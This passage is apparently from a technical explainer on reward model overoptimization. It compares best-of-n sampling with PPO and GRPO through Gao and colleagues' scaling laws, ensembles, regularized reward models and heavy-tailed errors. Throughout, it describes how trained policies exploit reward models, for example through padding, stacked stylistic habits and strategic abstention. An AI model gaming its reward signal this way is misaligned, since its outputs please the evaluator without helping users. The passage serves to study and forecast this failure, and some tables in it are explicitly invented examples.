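By 16 nats, four times the KL divergence at its peak, best-of-n has lost everything it gained. This follows from the form of the law, whatever the coefficients. Reinforcement learning loses all its gains at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, which in this example is almost 150 nats. (The last two rows stretch the best-of-n law far beyond the 10 nats at which anyone has checked it.)

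The formulas also suggest that the height of a peak is easier to forecast than its location. Suppose the true $\beta$ is 10% lower than a developer's estimate. For best-of-n in this example, the peak moves from 4 nats to 4.9 and becomes 11% higher. For reinforcement learning, it moves from 20 nats to 35 and becomes 19% higher. The formula for the reinforcement learning peak contains an exponential that magnifies small errors in $\beta$, so a developer could stop training far too early or too late. The curve is flat near its peak, though, so stopping somewhat early loses little gold reward.

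Gao and colleagues also used the reinforcement learning law to estimate the value of fresh human feedback. Suppose a developer splits training into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round can be added together, the final gold reward is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a single round. They didn't test this, and they expected the law to fail once the rounds became short enough.

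### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization

Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence shows little about which has exploited the reward model more, and Gao and colleagues warn against such comparisons. They found that PPO needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. At 9 nats in the table above, best-of-n is well past its peak while the reinforcement learning policy is still improving.

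Best-of-n uses very little KL divergence for the reward it gains. If rewards are again normally distributed and the reward model makes no errors, the best of 1,000 responses is 3.24 standard deviations above the average. The limit set by Aouad and colleagues for the same KL divergence, 5.91 nats, is 3.44 standard deviations, so no policy at that distance could do much better.

PPO uses more KL divergence than best-of-n because it moves away from the initial policy step by step, and not every part of a step raises the reward. If the initial policy opens half of its replies with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to make it always open with "Sure", the KL divergence rises by $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, without making the replies any better. That increase is more than the total KL divergence of best-of-4. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in PPO runs grew roughly with the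 square of the number of steps, so its square root, $d$, grew roughly in proportion to training time.

Some small changes to a policy raise the average proxy reward a great deal while adding very little KL divergence. Suppose a response has an initial probability of one in a trillion, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. Raising its probability to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average proxy reward but only 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. The gold reward hardly changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proves a general version of this. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward without being any better than the initial policy. This result doesn't settle whether best-of-n can find such rare exploits.

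The same KL divergence can affect true quality differently under best-of-n than under reinforcement learning, or as OpenAI wrote in its post, "not all nats are equal." In OpenAI's early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Matching that distance with best-of-n would take about 60,000 samples per prompt, but a developer doesn't necessarily need that many, because true quality peaks at a smaller KL divergence under best-of-n. A test that stops at a thousand samples, or 6 nats, may already show a decline that would appear under PPO only at a much larger KL divergence.

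Researchers also measure the KL divergence differently for the two methods. Coste and colleagues used the standard formula for best-of-n, which gave 8.4 nats at their largest $n$. For PPO, they estimated it from the policy's responses. The obvious estimate, the average logarithm of the probability ratio, is noisy and can be negative, so they averaged half the square of that logarithm instead. This is accurate only when the trained policy is close to the initial one. A response with a log ratio of 20 adds 20 to the obvious estimate and 200 to theirs. Their PPO plots run to 150, and they caution that this scale differs from the one for best-of-n.

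### Matching on proxy reward

Proxy reward is a better basis than KL divergence for comparing best-of-n with PPO, since both methods work by raising it and its scale is the same for both when they share a reward model. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike than they had when plotted against KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen a similar match with human judges.

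The match wasn't exact. Early in training, PPO had a larger proxy–gold gap, so it needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n. Later, PPO's gold reward peaked higher than best-of-n's. A developer who used a best-of-n curve to predict a PPO run's gold reward would therefore overestimate it early in training and underestimate its peak. Reward model A in the invented example above follows the later pattern, with gold reward peaking at 1.6 under best-of-n and 1.8 in training.

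RL training already computes the proxy reward, so a developer can use best-of-n to estimate the gold reward at any step. The developer finds the $n$ at which best-of-n gives the same proxy reward as the current policy and uses the gold reward at that $n$ as the estimate. When the proxy reward passes the point where the gold reward began to fall under best-of-n, the developer has a reason to collect gold scores.

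This approach is limited because reinforcement learning can push the proxy reward higher than best-of-n can at any practical $n$. In the invented example, the best-of-n results end at a proxy reward of 2.8, but the peak in training comes at 3.5, so the developer has to extrapolate beyond the end of the curve.

Forecasting before training is even harder, because the developer must also predict how far the proxy reward will rise. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory law for this. The proxy reward appeared to grow linearly with $d$, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n results poorly. For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, extrapolations to larger KL divergences were too low.

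A KL penalty also weakens the match between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence than policies trained without one, but no measurable gain in gold reward. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, a best-of-n curve would overestimate the gold reward of a penalized run even more. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments for this reason. The result may not hold in every training setup, but many developers train with a penalty.

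### From one set of coefficients to the other

A developer would benefit most from a formula that converts the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of a best-of-n curve into those of a training run. Gao and colleagues fitted the two sets of coefficients separately and did not give such a formula. No later paper appears to have published one.

The results suggest that predicting $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ from best-of-n coefficients wouldn't be simple. As the reward model gets larger, both coefficients change under best-of-n, but only $\beta$ changes under reinforcement learning. A developer could still train policies on a few reward models, fit a curve from the best-of-n coefficients to $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, and use it to predict $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ for the other reward models. This would take several full training runs, and the curve might not hold for another algorithm, learning rate or family of reward models.

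A ranking of reward models carries over from best-of-n to PPO more easily than exact values do. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ under both methods, so they ranked as more robust under both. But those reward models came from the same family, had the same training data, and differed only in size. The ranking is less certain to match for reward models that differ in data or design, which are the ones a developer usually has to choose between.

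### Newer models and GRPO

Other researchers have reproduced the general shape of the curves more often than the laws. Coste and colleagues saw similar trends with open models, for both best-of-n and PPO. With best-of-n, though, they found the decline hard to observe even at 12,500 samples, so they used reward models trained with a quarter of the labels flipped to make it easier to see. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) ran PPO for 15 epochs with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion, and the gold reward again rose and then fell.

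There is less evidence for GRPO. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall of true reward in legal reasoning. The policy switched to a different mode of output, which the paper describes as strategic abstention, so the failure wasn't purely a loss of ability. Such a sudden switch might not follow a smooth law, and a best-of-n test would show it only if the initial policy already abstained sometimes.

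The scaling laws for GRPO describe how reward changes over the course of training, not how gold reward changes with distance from the initial policy. *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fitted reward curves for four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The reward rose slowly, then quickly, and then leveled off, with almost no gain after about 80% of one pass through the data. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) points out that the parameters of such curves are fitted to the data and not explained by how training works. The curves can help a developer decide when more training would waste compute, but they can't locate a peak in gold reward, because a curve that only levels off has no peak. No one seems to have fitted the reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues to GRPO runs.

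*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies newer reward models that generate their verdicts as text. It doesn't fill this gap either, because its policies were trained with online DPO, which learns directly from pairwise preferences.

Aouad and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment of the original kind. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. Their theory predicts that the peak gold reward grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results without label noise. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, and the statistical tests couldn't distinguish between the two. Growth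 in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse.

Under either of the better-fitting formulas, extra data brings quickly diminishing returns. In their theory, collecting ten times as many comparisons extends the useful KL divergence by at most 2.3 nats, however many the developer already has. The theory gives an upper limit on the gold reward but does not describe how the reward declines with further optimization. The reward model in their proof makes the best possible use of its data, so its scores are right on average even for the responses that optimization selects, whereas real reward models overrate those responses.

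Aouad and colleagues also checked whether the result held for reinforcement learning, and the fit was almost identical. Instead of training a policy, they took the same 8,192 responses per prompt and gave more weight to those with a higher proxy reward, using the exponential weighting that exactly solves the reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty. This approximates an ideal training run, but it can only reuse responses from the initial policy's pool, and its KL divergence can't exceed $\log 8{,}192$, or about 9 nats. PPO and GRPO have neither restriction, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with actual policy training to future work.

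## The case that best-of-n forecasts reinforcement learning

Researchers usually check a reward model by counting how often it agrees with people about pairs of existing responses. In an appendix to their summarization paper, Stiennon and colleagues proposed a harder check, in which people judge the results of optimizing against the reward model or any other automatic metric. They could use best-of-n to test both ROUGE and a reward model, even though the two score summaries on unrelated scales, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which summaries best-of-n picks.

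Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from a supervised model of 1.3 billion parameters and raised $n$ to 2,048, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.6 nats from that model. They selected summaries separately with ROUGE, their main reward models, and an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters as much data. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level, and fell much faster after the peak. The usual check, agreement with labelers, showed the problem less clearly. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised model, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained on human feedback. Stiennon and colleagues note that earlier researchers who trained summarizers with reinforcement learning had also found ROUGE an unreliable target, so best-of-n and reinforcement learning led to the same conclusion in this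 case.

They also compared best-of-n with PPO, varying $n$ for best-of-n and the KL penalty for PPO. At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from the two methods to be similar in quality, although the PPO policies were farther from the initial policy. This is the most direct early evidence that best-of-n forecasts reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues later found a similar match with a gold reward model.

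The paper marks this result "not shown" and gives no numbers for it. Its training data does include 1,186 human comparisons between best-of-n summaries and PPO summaries optimized against the same early reward model. Of these, 752 involved best-of-8, 218 best-of-64 and 216 best-of-512, with a different PPO policy for each value of $n$. If the result is based on these comparisons, the margin of error for best-of-64 and best-of-512 is almost seven percentage points, so the labelers could have had a modest preference that the researchers couldn't detect.

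### Why the two methods should agree

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both start from the initial policy and move probability toward responses with a high proxy reward. As shown earlier, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its quantile:

$$\pi_{\text{bon}}(y\mid x) = n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)$$

where $F(y)$ is the quantile, written $u$ in the earlier derivation. With $n=16$, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as probable, while one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less probable.

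For reinforcement learning, a similar formula describes the policy that training would reach if it solved its objective perfectly. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The training objective for a prompt then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

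Only the last term depends on the policy $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. With $\beta=0.5$, each extra point of proxy reward makes a response 7.4 times as probable relative to the others.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) places both formulas in one family. Each multiplies a response's initial probability by a function that never decreases as the proxy reward rises. Other properties of the response, such as its length, truth and gold reward, affect this function only through the proxy reward.

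Suppose one in ten responses with a proxy reward of 3 is a fluent fabrication. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both change how often responses with that score appear, but one in ten of them is still a fabrication. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this for the ideal trained policy, and for best-of-n it follows from the formula. Both methods therefore make the responses that the reward model overrates more common, in the same proportions at each score.

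The gold reward then depends on a single curve, which gives the average gold reward of the initial policy's responses at each proxy reward. If the curve is a straight line, any two policies from this family with the same average proxy reward also have the same average gold reward. This would explain why quality matched at equal reward in the experiments. If the curve turns down at high proxy rewards, both methods reach the downturn as they raise the proxy reward.

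When the average gold reward is a curved function of the proxy reward, the spread of the proxy scores matters as well as their average. Suppose that the initial policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 and the ideal policy with $\beta=0.57$ both raise the average to 1.77. But the standard deviation falls to 0.54 under best-of-16 and stays at 1 under the ideal policy, so 11% of the ideal policy's responses score above 3, compared with 2% for best-of-16. If the average gold reward at proxy reward $r$ is $r - 0.2r^2$, which peaks at $r=2.5$, the overall average gold reward rises by 1.28 under best-of-16 and by 1.14 under the ideal policy, so best-of-16 gives a close but slightly optimistic forecast.

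### When the two policies nearly coincide

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when best-of-n and the ideal policy are exactly the same. If scores are continuous, this happens only when the share of the initial policy's responses scoring below $r$ is

$$F(r) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r-b}{\beta(n-1)}\right), \qquad r \le b$$

where $b$ is the highest possible score. In other words, the amount by which responses fall short of the maximum must follow an exponential distribution with an average of $\beta(n-1)$. If the average shortfall is 2 points, best-of-5 equals the ideal policy with $\beta=0.5$, and best-of-21 equals the one with $\beta=0.1$. Real responses are discrete, but this makes little difference. With 100 equally likely responses, scores of the same form and $n=10$, the KL divergence between the two policies is below 0.0001 nats. The required shape is a more serious restriction, because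 scores have to be most common just below the maximum. A reward model whose scores form a bell curve doesn't meet the condition.

The two policies can also become more similar as responses get longer. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved this in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) for a simplified language model that chooses every token independently, with a reward that adds up a fixed score for each token. They allow both methods $\delta$ nats of KL divergence per token, so best-of-n draws $n = e^{m\delta}$ samples for a response of $m$ tokens. As $m$ grows, the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by $m$, approaches zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on the few before it and the reward adds up scores for neighboring tokens.

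These assumptions are far from practice. With $\delta=0.05$ and 500 tokens, the theorem requires about 72 billion samples. It also concerns only the divergence per token, so the total divergence can keep growing. For example, if the total rose from 10 nats at 100 tokens to 100 nats at 10,000 tokens, the divergence per token would still fall from 0.1 to 0.01 nats. Finally, a reward model's judgment of a whole argument generally isn't a sum of local scores, as a penalty for repeated words is.

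In small simulations with random policies and rewards, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues found closer agreement than their theorem guarantees. For every $n$ up to 1,000, the KL divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats with more than 1,000 possible outputs, and stayed below 0.5 nats with fewer than ten. But they defined the reward as the logarithm of a probability. If they drew those probabilities uniformly and then normalized them, the rewards had exactly the exponential shape that makes the policies coincide, and other rewards might produce less agreement.

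Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n nearly matches ideal reinforcement learning for any continuous distribution of scores if training maximizes the score's quantile $F$ instead of the raw score. The ideal policy then multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(cF)$, where the KL penalty determines $c$. No other policy at the same KL divergence has a better chance of outscoring a response from the initial policy, and best-of-n's chance is within one percentage point of that optimum at every $n$. This guarantee doesn't extend to training on raw scores.

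For raw scores, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by the ideal policy under what it calls strong assumptions, with a $\beta$ that shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. In the normal example above, the $\beta$ that matches best-of-n's average proxy reward is 0.57 for 16 samples and 0.31 for 1,000. Developers often use much smaller penalties, and Coste and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 in many of their PPO runs. On the example's scale, the ideal policy for that penalty would raise the average proxy reward by 100 standard deviations, though a real training run stops long before that.

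#### Does PPO get close to the ideal policy?

The theoretical case compares best-of-n with an ideal policy, so it applies to a PPO run only if the run ends near that policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues also prove a result that can help check this without assuming independent tokens. If a policy's average proxy reward is $\varepsilon$ below the highest that any policy could have at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, its KL divergence from the ideal policy is at most $\varepsilon/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty that produces an ideal policy at that distance from the reference policy.

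Best-of-n does well on this check. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,000 falls only 0.2 standard deviations short of the maximum, which puts it within 0.7 nats of the ideal policy. For a PPO policy that had moved 20 nats and raised the proxy reward by three standard deviations, the maximum would be 6.3 standard deviations and the bound would be 21 nats. That is more than the policy's distance from where it started, so the result would provide no evidence that the policy resembles the ideal one. This is a realistic concern because PPO typically uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. The theory gives good support for the forecast when training is close to ideal, but only experiments can show how well the forecast holds for actual training runs.

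### Ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

Researchers have also tested whether a change that makes reward models more robust under best-of-n does the same under PPO. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles. They combined the scores of five reward models, which differed only in random seed, by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. An error in one reward model is less likely to appear in all five, so the last two methods should make that error harder to exploit.

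Under best-of-n with reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average for single reward models. With a quarter of the training labels flipped, the gain was up to about 75%. Using an ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its members' scores prevented any visible overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, but using the plain average did not when the labels were noisy.

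The results under PPO were similar. The lowest-score and variance-penalized ensembles reduced overoptimization and matched or beat single reward models at every KL penalty. To eliminate overoptimization, Coste and colleagues also had to add a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the gold reward. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble generally helped under both best-of-n and PPO, while a fifth made little difference. A developer with only the best-of-n results would have chosen the right kind of reward model, but might have wrongly concluded that it needed no KL penalty.

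The size of the benefit carried over less well. Coste and colleagues compared responses optimized against an ensemble with responses optimized against a single reward model, and counted how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's. A win rate of 50% means no benefit. These are results with a quarter of the labels flipped:

| Size of each reward model | Type of ensemble | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, PPO |
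|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Average | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| 7 million | Variance-penalized | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | Variance-penalized | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Average | 72.3% | 56.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Variance-penalized | 73.8% | 63.1% |

With the largest reward models, the average ensemble's lead over 50% was 22.3 points under best-of-n and 6.2 under PPO. With the smallest, it had almost no lead left under PPO. The variance-penalized ensemble held up better. Its lead was 45% smaller under PPO than under best-of-n at 1.3 billion parameters but 59% larger at 44 million, so no fixed conversion factor would have predicted the PPO results from the best-of-n results.

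At 1.3 billion parameters, the win rates of the average and variance-penalized ensembles also differed by only 1.5 points under best-of-n, but by almost seven under PPO. Some of the discrepancy between best-of-n and PPO may come from the training settings, since PPO ran for 6,000 steps with the largest reward models and 3,000 with the others. Win rates also varied more among single reward models under PPO.

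The same reward model weakness can look different under each method. Coste and colleagues asked for the closest airport to Seattle. Best-of-n against a single reward model produced the right airport and an irrelevant claim about direct flights from San Francisco. The PPO policy also named the right airport, then repeated that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines until the response was several times as long. Both responses are padded, which fits a reward model that favors length, but a reader of the best-of-n response might not guess how bad the padding would become in training.

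### Reward models that keep their language skills

In 2024, a different change to reward model training produced a similar pattern. The new final layer that turns a language model into a reward model usually starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the rest of the network has learned about language. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original final layer alongside the new one and trained both. The network had to keep predicting the text of preferred responses while it learned to score them. The total loss was

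$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the language task.

They labeled 20,000 comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained regularized and ordinary reward models on them, and used these reward models for both best-of-n and PPO. The initial policy for both methods was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the test set had 1,000 new prompts.

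Best-of-n ran to 405 samples, or 5 nats. Among reward models built on Mistral 7B, the regularized one reached an average gold reward of 1.5 and the ordinary one 0.5. For some unregularized reward models, the gold reward leveled off or fell beyond 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Under PPO, their gold reward began to fall early in training while the proxy reward kept rising, but the regularized model's gold reward rose along with its proxy reward. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the regularized model's gold reward still peaked above 1.0 under both methods and did not decline significantly, while overoptimization became more severe for most of the other models.

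Yang, Ding and colleagues concluded that PPO was more prone than best-of-n to exploit the reward models. They published the PPO results only as plots, so the gains can't be compared exactly. But the best way to train a reward model was the same under both methods, and the alternatives did worse under PPO than the best-of-n results had suggested. It is less clear whether the alternatives ranked in the same order. Under best-of-n, ensembles and a training loss with an added margin both improved on the ordinary reward model. For PPO, they report only that the alternatives' gold rewards declined early, without ranking them.

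### From training methods to individual reward models

Both studies support using best-of-n to choose between ways of training reward models. A developer who has settled on one way, however, may still have several reward models to choose from, perhaps with different random seeds or slightly different data. Agreement on the choice of training method doesn't imply agreement on the order of these reward models. Here are invented gold rewards for six of them:

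| Reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Regularized 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Regularized 2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Regularized 3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Regularization raises the average result from 0.6 to 1.4 under best-of-n and from 0.5 to 1.9 under PPO. But among the three regularized reward models, and also among the three unregularized ones, the order under PPO is the reverse of the order under best-of-n. A developer who chose the regularized model with the best result under best-of-n would get the worst of the three under PPO. The rank correlation across all six is still 0.54, because the large difference between the groups outweighs the reversals within them.

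This could easily happen in practice. An ensemble or a regularized reward model corrects many errors at once, so it is likely to help under any method that raises the proxy reward. Two reward models that differ only in their seed may have similar errors on most responses, and which one ranks higher may depend on a few responses that become common under best-of-n or reinforcement learning but not both. Published results may also exaggerate the agreement between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, since researchers have less reason to publish a new training method that helps under best-of-n and fails under PPO.

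Coste and colleagues ran each of their five single reward models through both best-of-n and PPO and plotted each model's results separately. But their main comparison used averages, and they didn't examine whether the models ranked in the same order under both methods. Five models would have been too few to settle this anyway, because two unrelated rankings of five models would have a rank correlation of 0.5 or higher more than a fifth of the time.

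## The case that best-of-n misses what reinforcement learning finds

A reward model can pass a best-of-n test and still fail when a policy is trained against it. The usual explanation for such a *false pass* is that best-of-n only chooses among $n$ responses sampled from the initial policy, so it can make a response at most $n$ times as probable as before. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a policy that learns to exploit the reward model on one prompt can then do so on others.

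### An exploit that the pool almost never contains

Suppose the initial policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular worthless response, and the reward model gives that response two points more than every other response, all of which get equal scores. Best-of-n returns this exploit whenever it is among the $n$ samples. That happens on 0.1% of prompts at $n=1{,}000$ and on 5.8% at $n=60{,}000$.

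A test with 500 prompts and 1,000 responses to each has a 39% chance of containing the exploit at least once. If it appears once, the average gold reward falls by 1/500 of the drop on that prompt, which is too little to see on a plot.

The ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the exploit's odds grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the policy produces it 99.8% of the time. This costs about 13.8 nats of KL divergence. The penalty for that is 1.38 points, less than the two points of extra reward. More generally, an exploit with a small initial probability $p$ and a reward advantage $\Delta$ takes over when

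$$\Delta > \beta \log\frac{1}{p}$$

The switch is abrupt. At $\beta=0.2$, the ideal policy produces the same exploit only 2% of the time. The KL divergence needed to adopt an exploit grows slowly as the exploit gets rarer, so a one-in-a-trillion exploit takes only twice as many nats as a one-in-a-million exploit.

### How training reaches rare responses

PPO and GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it, and a training run may sample fewer responses than a best-of-n test does. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), Huang, Xia and colleagues sampled 51,200 responses in the whole of training on a dialogue task. If an exploit's probability stayed at one in a million per response, a run of that length would have a 5% chance of sampling it even once.

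The case for false passes therefore depends on intermediate steps. Suppose the exploit consists of six habits: an opening compliment, bold text, bullet points, emojis, a claim of expertise and a closing offer of help. Each appears independently in a tenth of the initial policy's responses and adds a third of a point to the proxy reward. One or two do no harm, but a response with all six is unreadable. The chance that a response has all six is again one in a million. On 95% of prompts, best-of-1,000 picks a response with three or four habits, which may still be quite good.

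Each habit appears in every large batch, so training can reinforce it separately. Once each habit appears in 90% of responses, 53% of responses have all six. If only the complete set raises the score, training has nothing to reinforce until the policy writes the whole exploit by chance, so both best-of-n and reinforcement learning would probably miss it.

Gao and colleagues write that best-of-n "searches very locally around the initial policy", while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Best-of-n also treats each prompt separately. Reinforcement learning updates weights that the policy uses for all prompts, so reinforcing compliments on one prompt tends to make them more common on others.

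There is good evidence that exploits generalize in this way. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that a reward model would overrate. In an experiment with a gold reward model, the policy succeeded on 99% of the training prompts and 100% of held-out prompts. But the training objective was designed to reward such responses, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary training finds them.

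### Noise and unfamiliar responses

*Regressional Goodhart* is the Goodhart taxonomy's name for the effect of random noise in the scores. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 2.5 and the gold reward by 1.25. Best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between the two rewards nearly doubles, but a plot of gold reward against proxy reward is still a straight line.

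Under *extremal Goodhart*, when responses leave the range of the reward model's training data, that line bends and may turn down.

Best-of-$n$ with a moderate $n$ mostly shows the regressional effect because the responses it selects are still fairly ordinary. Roughly one in 16 of the initial policy's responses scores as high as a typical best-of-16 pick. If the training comparisons came from that policy or a similar one, they included many such responses. Best-of-$n$ also never makes a response more than $n$ times as probable as it was under the initial policy, so the reward model's mean squared error on the selected responses is at most $n$ times its mean squared error on the initial policy's responses.

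A best-of-n curve that is straight up to $n=64$ gives a good estimate of the noise in a reward model's scores but doesn't show where the curve will bend. Two reward models with equally noisy scores could have the same curve over that range and still fail at very different points in training.

An experiment by Bukharin and colleagues illustrates how little ordinary samples can reveal. They trained two reward models that differed only in random seed and measured how a measure of the models' disagreement correlated with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy but only −0.05 on responses from the initial policy, where disagreement was almost useless for spotting bad responses.

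The two effects also need different remedies. In Gao and colleagues' analysis of repeated training rounds, new human comparisons reduce the extremal loss but leave the regressional loss unchanged.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

Noise can also ruin optimization by itself if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. Their exact condition for a heavy tail is

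$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t>0$$

For reinforcement learning, they prove that a KL penalty can't guarantee a good result when the initial policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. They construct a policy that gives responses scoring above a threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. Those responses score at least $t$, so they raise the average by roughly $c$ or more, however high the threshold. The KL divergence is about

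$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$$

or less. This approaches zero as $t$ grows, because under a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$. If true quality is light-tailed, it can't rise much while the KL divergence is this small. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. But it only shows that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that the dynamics of training determine whether a run finds one.

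Their second model of optimization keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. This closely resembles best-of-n, which keeps roughly the top $1/n$ of responses. Here they assume that the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does. The errors must also be subexponential, which is a slightly stricter condition than being heavy-tailed. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining responses returns to the initial policy's average.

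For example, suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. Responses with a proxy reward of 3 have an average quality of 1.0, but the average falls to 0.4 at a proxy reward of 10 and to 0.04 at 100. The average quality under best-of-n is about 0.9 at $n=16$ and below 0.4 at $n=1{,}000$. An ordinary best-of-n test would reveal this failure, so heavy tails cause a false pass only when the extreme errors are too rare to appear in the pool.

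With light-tailed errors, both models of optimization can raise quality without limit if quality has no upper bound and is independent of the errors. Without independence, this can fail even when no tail is heavy. Suppose quality is normally distributed and only mediocre responses, with a quality between −1 and 1, have errors, which are normal with a larger spread. The highest proxy rewards then come from overrated mediocre responses, so the average quality can't end above 1.

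Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in open reward models. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, and the rewards looked approximately normal. For random sequences of tokens, the rewards looked normal under a smaller reward model but were more ambiguous under Starling. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but a sample of 16,000 gives little evidence about one-in-a-million responses. If the tails really are light, they can't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the declines occur because the errors depend on quality, since optimizing for a large error can also produce features that people dislike.

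They then searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but its probability under Llama was around $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the initial policy and gain only about 0.02 points. By the rule above, the exploit takes over only if $\beta$ is below 0.0014, and no training run would sample it by chance.

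### Stronger versions of the test

The simplest way to address a possible false pass is to increase $n$. For a one-in-a-million exploit to appear on half the prompts, $n$ has to be about 693,000. At the rate Coste and colleagues reported, drawing and scoring that many responses to each of 500 prompts would take about 19,000 GPU-hours, as much GPU time as 25 of the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues. Reading the highest-scoring responses in an existing pool takes far less compute, and a person may notice a single bizarre response that has no visible effect on the average.

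Another option is to train the policy briefly, then draw the pool from the partly trained policy. This should help because, as Huang, Xia and colleagues explain, the policy changes during training while the reward model stays fixed, which makes the reward model's errors worse. In the example with six habits, suppose early training raises the frequency of each habit from 10% to 50%. One response in 64 then has all six, so a pool of 1,000 will almost certainly contain one.

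However, the 20 reward models can no longer share a pool, because each pushes the policy in a different direction. Each would need a tenth of a PPO run, which takes about 77 GPU-hours, and then a new pool. There is also little direct evidence of how much these pools improve the forecast.

#### Repeated rounds of selection

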